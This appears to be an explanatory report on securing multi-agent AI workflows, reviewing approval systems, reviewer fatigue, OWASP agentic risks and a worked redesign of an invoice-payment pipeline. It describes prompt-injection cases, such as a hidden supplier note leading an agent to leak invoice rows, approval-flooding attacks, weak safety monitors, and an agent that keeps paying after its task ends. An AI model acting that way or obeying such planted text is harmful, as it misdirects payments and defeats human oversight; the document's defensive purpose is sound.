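A refusal of this kind does not have to end the task. In *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications*, Hong (2026) changed a delivery address after someone had approved it. Both systems he compared refused to use the new address, and a component of his own system, AZOWL, asked for a new approval on the same task. The pilots were small, with 28 runs in total, and used mock services.

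### What EffectMatch caught, and what it can't catch

Zhang and colleagues used the request and the business rules to work out in advance the correct result for each of twelve shopping, customer-support and travel tasks. They then introduced faults such as a missing change or an altered value. EffectMatch rejected all 117 incorrect results and accepted all 36 clean runs. A more conventional safeguard, which discarded the work whenever a tool reported an error, accepted all 117 incorrect results.

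On a larger set of 206 tasks, the conventional safeguard also discarded 21 correct results because the agent had hit an error and recovered. EffectMatch kept all 21. The targets came from earlier clean runs, so this test shows that the comparison works when someone supplies the right answer, but not whether an application could have written that answer beforehand.

Removing the single-use rule let a repeated request take effect a second time in all 20 runs. Removing the saved outcome let a dependent step start after a known mismatch, also in all 20 runs.

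This caution can hold up approved work. In 90 runs, the researchers stopped the program after it had saved a correct result but before it had recorded the outcome. EffectMatch held back the later steps in all 90 until somebody could reconcile the records. By Deng and colleagues' standard, this leaves approved work unfinished, although the software does detect that it is unfinished. The checks add only about a thousandth of a second to a typical local task.

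EffectMatch can't undo a change that has already taken effect on a remote service. A bank, for example, won't hold a payment open for inspection, so EffectMatch can only control the request, check the result and block the next step. In tests on GitHub, it detected all 40 changed titles and stopped the step that followed, but the titles stayed changed.

It also can't detect an error in the manifest itself, for example when the supplier's record already contained a fraudster's account. Someone also has to be able to state the result in advance, which is easier for a payment than for a task like handling a complaint. The tests used faults that the researchers introduced, so an attacker might find a route to a lasting change that the software doesn't monitor.

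### How OpenAI's kit pauses and resumes

When OpenAI's Agents SDK pauses a run for approval, the request may come from an agent nested inside another agent. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the request then appears on the outer run with the agent's name, the tool and the details of the call. A person approves or rejects it there, and the application resumes the original top-level agent. If an orchestrator agent has called a payer agent as a tool, resuming only the payer would be a mistake.

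When several requests are waiting, a person can decide some and leave the rest. The decided calls go ahead, and the run pauses again for the others. Deng and colleagues also replayed approved actions in this kit and in LangGraph, and found none of the losses they had seen in CrewAI and ADK. The replays were few, so they don't rule out other faults.

By default, an approval covers one call, which the kit identifies by a number. A developer can set `always_approve=True` to extend it to every later call to that tool in the same run, even after the application saves and reloads the state. If the manager approves one payment this way, the payer can then make payments to other accounts without further approval. This resembles the one-time consent in Claude Code, except that the extended approval ends with the run.

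The kit's approvals are also looser than EffectMatch's: OpenAI's guide describes no expiry for a waiting request and no check that the supplier's record is still the same, so the application has to add both. OpenAI does advise storing a version marker with a run that may wait a long time, so that the run isn't restored with the wrong code if the prompts or tools change. For security work, it recommends refusing the action if the review times out or the reviewer becomes unavailable, which would be a sensible rule for payments as well.

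### What people notice when they approve

Audits of whether an approval or refusal takes effect assume that the person made the right decision. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how what the person sees affects whether they decide correctly. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send the auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

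Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
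| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

According to the last display, report.csv comes from raw invoice rows, and sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. The display links this statement to the events in the log, but the reviewer decides whether sending the file would break the rule.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The arrangement made no difference when the problem ran through several intermediate steps, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of unsafe requests, though they knew they were there to review them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks to do with a compromised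 agent, and fewer than one in ten noticed that it was misleading them. People with technical expertise sometimes did worse.

Some faults don't show in the request. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to review 38 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair looked identical, but one would have a hidden harmful effect. The model approved both requests in 8 pairs and blocked both in the other 30, so it allowed 8 harmful actions and blocked 30 harmless ones. A human reviewer with the same information couldn't have told them apart either.

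### How people deal with too many prompts

Many people stop reading approval prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read them carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that human review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge. The command `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

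One of these sources is a small sample and the other is a collection of failures, so neither shows how often fatigue causes harm. But the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described the same habit of clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when they were short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore be weak evidence of whether anyone trusts the agent.

An attacker who floods the reviewer with requests can succeed even when the software ties each approval to an exact effect. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated this attack. It always succeeded against one simulated reviewer when the number of requests was unlimited. With limits, it still succeeded about half the time, however carefully the software tied each approval to its effect.

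### Fewer approvals, or one for every consequential action

One response is for agent software to ask users for approval less often and explain more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84%. This helps only if the sandbox is set up correctly. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a model of how people find and repair an agent's errors to choose a few checkpoints during a task. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred this to checking only at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The main experiment didn't include checking every step, and it covered ordinary mistakes, not attacks.

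*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. In the study, 113 people outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions. One group was asked to approve each action. A second saw only the actions that a model passed on to them. A third began by writing standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid each of four kinds of action.

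| | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model decides what to pass on | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people with standing rules saw fewer prompts but blocked less. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway, and they approved 67% of the overreach they saw. The people who were asked to approve every action approved only 40%. The reason isn't clear, but writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The groups differed in several ways, and some of the third group joined later without random assignment, so the result doesn't show that fewer prompts cause worse decisions. But it is evidence against assuming that people who see fewer prompts will review the remaining ones more carefully.

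Choosing which actions should trigger an approval prompt is also difficult. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 agent actions were risky. Software could help pick out the decisions that matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues tested eight models on this task in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026). On sessions from real programmers, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, even with a method that organised the evidence for it. A payment that such a monitor overlooks would go through without anyone seeing it.

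Yan's participants each answered at most 18 prompts in a few minutes, too short a session to show much fatigue. Nearly two-fifths of the assistant's actions in that study were overreach, and half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe. Someone who approves payments for a living may see one bad request in thousands, and would probably be less alert than the participants in either study.

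The two positions are easier to reconcile if one decision covers many actions. If the company has 40 invoices to pay, the finance manager could approve one list that gives the amount and account for each. Software could then hold each payment to its line on the list, refuse any other payment, and keep the total within the session's budget. A single prompt would cover every consequential action, but the manager would have to read all 40 lines, and none of these studies tested that. The application could make the list easier to review by comparing each account with the ledger and listing new or recently changed accounts first.

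Approval in advance works less well when an agent finds out what it needs to do as it goes along. In such cases, programmers seem to be moving from approval to supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research that found experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more. An interruption can save a piece of code, but it would usually come too late to stop a bank transfer, so payments need a decision beforehand.

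A company can also watch for signs that its reviewers have stopped reading the requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when requests get more complicated. It also suggests rotating people between tasks. A more direct test would be to occasionally add an invoice with the wrong account to the manager's list, with the payment tool disconnected, and see whether the manager rejects it.

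## A review of one workflow before its run

Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether the invoice workflow may run this week. The company and figures are invented, and the design contains deliberate faults. The run covers 40 invoices, with a limit of £5,000 per payment and £50,000 in total.

Forty payments of £5,000 would come to £200,000, so the second limit of £50,000 a week could stop the run after ten payments. It caps the company's weekly losses, but the company could still lose that much to ten false invoices. The first limit is easier to get round, because a supplier can split a bill for £9,000 into two for £4,500. A program can flag this by adding up each supplier's invoices.

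In the submitted design, the orchestrator is an agent that calls the four subagents. The report writer produces a weekly report for the finance staff and emails each supplier to say a payment is on its way.

### The control table and the data table

The control table lists which agent may call which.

| Caller | Reader | Matcher | Payer | Report writer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
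| Reader | – | No | No | No |
| Matcher | No | – | No | No |
| Payer | No | No | – | No |
| Report writer | No | No | No | – |

The data table lists what each party receives and from whom, including parties that aren't agents.

| From | Content | To |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier | Email with an invoice | Reader |
| Reader | Supplier, invoice number, amount, bank account | Matcher |
| Ledger | Orders, balances, credit terms, staff notes | Matcher |
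| Matcher | Matched invoices, with amount and bank account | Payer |
| Matcher | Match results, with the supplier's ledger record | Report writer |
| Payer | The bank's replies | Report writer |
| Report writer | Weekly report | Finance staff |
| Report writer | Payment notice | Supplier |
| All four subagents | Status reports | Orchestrator |

A supplier's email can affect a payment even though the control table shows that the reader can't call the payer. The matcher checks only the amount against the company's order, then copies the bank account from the invoice into its results. The account number therefore passes from the email to the reader, the matcher and then the payer. Each agent makes only the calls it is allowed to make, so someone who saw only the control table might miss this path.

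The second path runs from the ledger through the matcher and the report writer to a supplier. The report writer composes each notice from the supplier's whole ledger record, so a notice could include a staff member's remark that the supplier is overcharging. The control table can't show this path because it has no row or column for the ledger or the suppliers, which neither call an agent nor receive a call. The report writer also looks like the least dangerous agent in that table, since it can't pay anyone.

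Approval screens can hide the same paths. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes screens that show one agent's general intention while other agents call payment tools and change financial records. The screens do not show the combined sequence. If the payer asks the finance manager to approve £1,850 for a familiar supplier, the request does not show that the account number came from an email.

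### A record for each link

The reviewer then fills in the same six entries for every link. The table below shows each call with the data that the called agent receives.

| | Call to reader | Call to matcher | Call to payer | Call to report writer | Reports back to orchestrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decider | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Each subagent |
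| Authority passed | Read the invoice mailbox | Read the whole ledger | Pay any account, within the limits | Email any address | None |
| Content and source | Emails from suppliers | Invoice details from the reader, records from the ledger | Amount and account from the invoice | Ledger records from the matcher, bank replies from the payer | Status messages, which may repeat a supplier's words |
| Check at the boundary | Invoice has a number, an amount and an account | Amount agrees with the order | Amount is within both limits | None | None |
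| Stop condition | 40 invoices read | Amount differs from the order | A limit is reached | None | None |
| Evidence kept | Original email | Match result | Bank's receipt | Sent emails | List of calls |

The blank check entries in the last two columns are easy to find. The payer's column is complete, but the design is still unsafe because a limit on the amount doesn't establish who gets the money. The reviewer has to compare the check with the content above it and identify which parts nobody has checked.

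The stop conditions also need work. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes design advice called the Agentic AI Lens. One of its pages, *AGENTSEC06-BP02 Implement workflow orchestration security controls*, recommends allowing few retries and quarantining failed steps so that the workflow doesn't repeat a broken step indefinitely. Quarantine suits payments well, since a payment marked as failed may have gone through. Another page, *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation*, warns that two agents can wait for each other forever while every operation looks healthy. It recommends treating any wait beyond a set time as a suspected deadlock and responding automatically, by reassigning the task or alerting a person.

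The bank's receipt is also weak evidence, because it proves that the payer made a payment but not where the account number came from. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust the agent's outputs. An attacker who compromises a minor tool can then use the agent's access to approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the payments. The invoice company should therefore log the source of every account number with the payment, where no agent can edit it.

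### Redesigning the payment path

In the new design, the reader passes on the supplier number, the invoice number, the amount and a description of the goods. The handoff has no field for a bank account. AWS suggests giving each handoff format a version number so that the receiving agent can reject a handoff that doesn't match. Here, ordinary code rejects any handoff with an extra field before the matcher reads it.

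The matcher still does a task that suits a language model, working out that "4 oak boards" on an invoice means "timber, oak, qty 4" on an order. It receives only that supplier's open orders and returns an order number or a request for help. Code then confirms that the order belongs to the supplier and that enough of it remains unpaid to cover the invoice. The code takes the bank account from the supplier register, the part of the ledger that holds suppliers' bank details.

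The finance manager receives a list with one line per invoice, giving the payee's account, the amount and the invoice number. The payment tool accepts only a payment that matches an unused line, much as EffectMatch ties an approval to one exact result. Code builds the list from the register and the orders, without any text from an agent or a supplier, so an explanation written in an invoice to reassure the manager can't appear in the list.

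The payer has nothing left to decide once the manager has approved the list, so the company can replace the payer with a short program that pays each line. The control table also changes, because the manager's approval now starts the payments and the orchestrator can no longer start them.

The reviewer traces the email again and finds that it still influences the supplier, order and amount on a line. A false supplier number could direct money to the wrong supplier, but only if that supplier has a large enough open order. A second copy of an invoice fails if the first payment used up the order. A supplier that bills for goods it never delivered will still get paid, because the workflow doesn't check deliveries. The company could add that check or have the finance manager accept the risk.

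The register is also vulnerable, because a clerk at this company can change it based on an email alone. Any supplier whose account changed in the past 30 days therefore stays off the list until somebody phones them on a number the company already had.

### Redesigning the report path

The report writer no longer receives ledger records. For each payment notice, code puts the invoice number, the amount and the payment date into a fixed template and takes the recipient's address from the register. The report writer writes only the weekly report, using the match results and the bank's replies, and its email tool can send only to the finance team's mailbox.

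The reviewer traces the ledger data again and finds that only those three fields reach a supplier, who already knew two of them. The one remaining path in the other direction carries a supplier's text into the weekly report. That text could include a new phone number to call about bank details, so the phone check uses a number already on file.

The notices could also create a loop. If a supplier replies to a notice and the reply lands in the invoice mailbox, the reader will open it next week, so replies should go to a person.

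Finally, subagents may now report only one of three statuses to the orchestrator: "done", "failed" or "needs a person". These reports can therefore no longer carry the kind of false error message that redirected orchestrators in the Cornell Tech experiments.

### What a program can check, and what it can't

Some of this review can run automatically. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (Joshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes software in which one model plans a task, others carry out the parts, and another reviews the result. The plan is a graph of assignments, each with a brief, an agent type, a set of permitted capabilities and a list of the assignments it depends on.

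Before any work starts, a program checks that every assignment has its required fields and a unique name, that each dependency refers to an assignment that exists, and that no chain of dependencies leads back to its start. It also checks the dependency graph's size and whether the plan uses only permitted agents and capabilities. If the plan fails a check, the planner gets an error message it can use to correct the plan. Any follow-up work the reviewing model requests must pass the same checks, and a fixed limit on rounds stops the model from requesting work indefinitely.

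The submitted invoice design would pass all these checks. Its fields are complete, its references are valid, it has few assignments, and the company permits the payer to pay and the report writer to send email. The program would find no cycle, because the loop through a supplier's reply lies outside the graph. Joshi and colleagues say that the program checks whether the plan can run, while a reviewer must judge whether it covers the task and whether the output is good.

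A program could catch the payment fault if someone first wrote down the right requirement. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) proposes giving each step a contract, which states what must be true before the step starts and what it guarantees when it finishes. The workflow is acceptable only if each step's guarantees satisfy the next step's requirements. If the payer's contract required the account to come from the supplier register, a contract check would reject the link from the submitted matcher to the payer, because the matcher guarantees only that the amount agrees with an order.

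GraphFlow's proofs, however, rest on assumptions about what people, models and outside services do. No proof can establish that the reader read an invoice correctly. Morris and colleagues also haven't yet evaluated GraphFlow's proof checker. They report that 97% of 8,728 runs at three clinics finished, but those runs used an early prototype without the checker.

For the invoice workflow, the division of labour would look like this:

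| A program can check that | A person has to judge whether |
| --- | --- |
| Every link's record has all six entries | The stated check would stop a false invoice |
| Every agent and store in the tables exists | The tables leave out a link, such as a mailbox shared with another workflow |
| No payment or total exceeds its limit | The limits are right for this week |
| Each account is in the supplier register | The people who can edit the register are trustworthy and careful |
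| Payment notices contain only the three permitted fields | A supplier should see those fields |
| Each agent has only its permitted tools | The task needs that agent at all |

Joshi and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about giving the right-hand column to a reviewing model. On 53 clinical tasks, their full system with Claude Fable 5 scored 19.9 points higher on average than the model answering directly, but the median change was a loss of 1.5 points, and five tasks accounted for most of the gain. In one translation task, the system's internal notes about the run ended up in the answer, which still received a favourable grade. The report writer could make the same kind of mistake. None of Joshi and colleagues' benchmarks tested security, and they didn't measure how much the graph checks contributed.

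### What official and professional guidance adds

Before deciding, a reviewer may want to check published guidance for anything the tables missed. The best-known list is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the software security non-profit OWASP (2025) launched in December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* briefly defines the first nine items, and Microsoft defines the tenth. A reviewer can use these definitions to sort the items into control and data, which OWASP doesn't do.

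| OWASP item | Concerns | Example in the invoice workflow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Both | An email persuades the orchestrator to skip the matcher |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | Both | The report writer sends ledger notes with an email tool it is allowed to use |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Control | The payer inherits the finance manager's full access to the bank |
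| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Both | An altered email connector changes what the reader sees and does |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Control | The reader runs a program attached to an invoice |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Data | A planted note states that one supplier needs no matching |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Both | Somebody forges a message from the matcher |
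| 8. Cascading failures | Mostly data | One false account number passes through three agents |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | Both | A polished summary gets the manager to approve a false invoice |
| 10. Rogue agents | Control | The orchestrator keeps making payments after the task is finished |

Items 2 and 8 on the list cover the two dangerous paths, at least loosely. A reviewer using the list would know to look for these paths but would still need the data table to find them.

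The AWS pages are closer to a procedure. The handoffs page mostly covers data, and the orchestration page mostly covers control, including who may start, stop or change a workflow. AWS says an agent should pass a task to another agent if it lacks the skill the task needs, and to a person if the stakes are high, its confidence is low or it has used up its retries. A confidence check wouldn't catch the false account number, because nothing about the number would make an agent unsure, so payments have to count as high-stakes however confident the agent is.

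*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) is for organisations that control all their own agents, as the invoice company does. The paper, from the Gradient Institute with Australian government support, lists six ways in which agents fail together. Most concern data, such as errors that spread, information lost between agents, and agents that reinforce one another's mistakes. One, closer to control, is that agents each pursuing a sensible goal of their own can produce a bad result together. The paper focuses mainly on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones, and covers how to identify and analyse risks but not how to treat them.

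The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners concentrate on control. They recommend separate roles for orchestrating, reading and acting, strict controls on handoffs, an expiry time on every delegation, and human approval before any high-impact action. The system's designers or operators, not the agents, should decide which actions need approval. For data, they recommend validating inputs and checking the critical parts of an output against several sources.

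Two of the guidance's recommendations apply to the invoice workflow. The first is that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying £50,000 to outsiders is hard to call low-risk. Replacing the payer with a program partly addresses this, since agents then only prepare a list that a person approves, but a strict reader might still object to giving agents access to the ledger.

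The second is agreement among several agents. The six agencies recommend this for actions with moderate stakes, and recommend adding human approval when the stakes are high. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models can fail on the same input, so for the invoice workflow, a lookup in the register is better evidence than another agent's agreement.

### NIST's guidance in October 2026

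The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, and is writing supplements that adapt it to AI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, multi-agent systems are still a proposed topic, and the only outline NIST has released for discussion covers predictive AI. The title follows an executive order of September 2026 that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This wording requirement is the only binding rule in the guidance described here, and it doesn't apply to the invoice company.

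On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for agents' identities and permissions. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try. The principles mainly concern control, and NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet all of them.

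NIST has also considered how to avoid asking people for approval too often. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on an August NIST post, describes work on a "flight plan" that is approved in advance and limits what an agent may do. The finance manager's list of payments is a small version of such a plan.

On 16 October, NIST published another set of ten practices, on incident response, with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as voluntary and aimed at developers who train and evaluate advanced models, though National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that they can also apply to companies that deploy agents. One practice is to assess the risks before a run and start or resume it only when the organisation's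 leaders are satisfied.

Under the agencies' definition, an unauthorised payment by the invoice workflow's orchestrator would be a "control incident" only if nobody had instructed it. If a hidden instruction in an invoice caused the payment, the agencies would count it as instructed, so it would belong with ordinary cyberattacks instead. The company loses the same amount either way and probably won't know the cause on the first day, so its stop conditions should cover both.

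### Whether any of it binds, and what supports it

None of these documents binds the invoice company by itself, although a customer, insurer or regulator could require the company to follow one. In June 2026, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added a section on agents to Australia's technical standard for AI, but that standard is for government agencies.

| Guidance | Mainly concerns | Evidence behind it |
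| --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP | Both | Incidents for some items |
| AWS on handoffs | Data, and when to involve a person | No test results |
| AWS on orchestration | Control | No test results |
| Reid and colleagues | Data | They state that no mature standards exist |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Control | Invented scenarios; they describe current evaluation methods as immature |
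| NIST on identity | Control | Comments from more than 600 responses to an earlier paper |
| NIST and partners on incidents | Control | Established incident practice and NIST's experience of testing models |

An incident shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens or which control would have prevented it. AWS rates the risk of ignoring the advice on each of its two pages as "high" without citing a measurement, and it recommends its own products as part of the solution. The advice may well be right, and much of it agrees with the experiments on narrow permissions and checks outside the model. But nobody has shown that companies that follow one of these documents have fewer bad runs than those that don't.

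Nguyen and colleagues tried to compare such documents by scoring 16 of them against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's work ranked first, with 65.3% coverage. A language model generated the threats, and one expert did an initial review. The paper also claims that no framework covers a majority of any category, which is hard to reconcile with OWASP's 65.3%. Even an accurate score would measure how many threats a document mentions, not whether its advice works.

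### The decision

The reviewer rejects the submitted design and approves the redesigned one for a single run, which has two stages. In the first stage, the agents have no connection to the bank and prepare the list of payments. In the second, the program makes the payments on the list that the finance manager has approved.

The first condition is a rehearsal on 40 old invoices whose correct treatment the company already knows, because Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, with gradually more exposure to real harm. Two of the invoices should contain planted faults, one with a wrong account number and one with a hidden instruction. A clean rehearsal is only modest evidence that the agents are reliable. Morris and colleagues give the example of a ten-step process that works 90% of the time at each step and, if errors are independent, finishes correctly only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).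 By the same arithmetic, agents that got one invoice in 50 wrong would still have a 45% chance of getting through 40 without a mistake (0.98⁴⁰), so the manager still reads every line in the real run.

The other conditions are:

- The approval covers this week's invoices and expires at 5 p.m. on Friday.
- If the reader finds more than 40 invoices, the run stops and asks.
- The payment program stops at the first payment that doesn't match a line, and at the first missing reply from the bank. It doesn't retry.
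- A named member of the finance staff can stop either stage, and only the finance manager can restart it.
- The finance manager accepts in writing that nobody checks deliveries this week.

Suppose the first stage produces 40 invoices. Invoice 4711, for £8,400, is over the limit for a single invoice and needs a separate approval. The other 39 come to £43,600. Two of them, totalling £2,900, are from suppliers that recently changed their bank accounts, so they are held for a phone call. The manager approves the remaining 37, for £40,700. The limit for the run should fall from £50,000 to £40,700, because the company needed the higher figure only while it didn't know the total.

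Next week's invoices need a new approval of the run but not a new review of the design, provided that the design is the same. The company should repeat the review if any of the following changes:

- an agent, its model, its instructions or its tools, including a tool's description
- the fields in a handoff, even if the new field looks harmless
- a recipient of the report or the notices
- either limit, or the rule for suppliers with new accounts
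- who can edit the supplier register, the list of payments or the log
- who else uses the invoice mailbox or any other store the agents can reach

The company should also repeat the review after any run that stopped for a reason nobody can explain, even if the company lost no money. A program can detect most of the listed changes by comparing the current settings with a saved copy, but it can't detect a change in who edits the register, such as when the clerk goes on holiday and lends a colleague the password.
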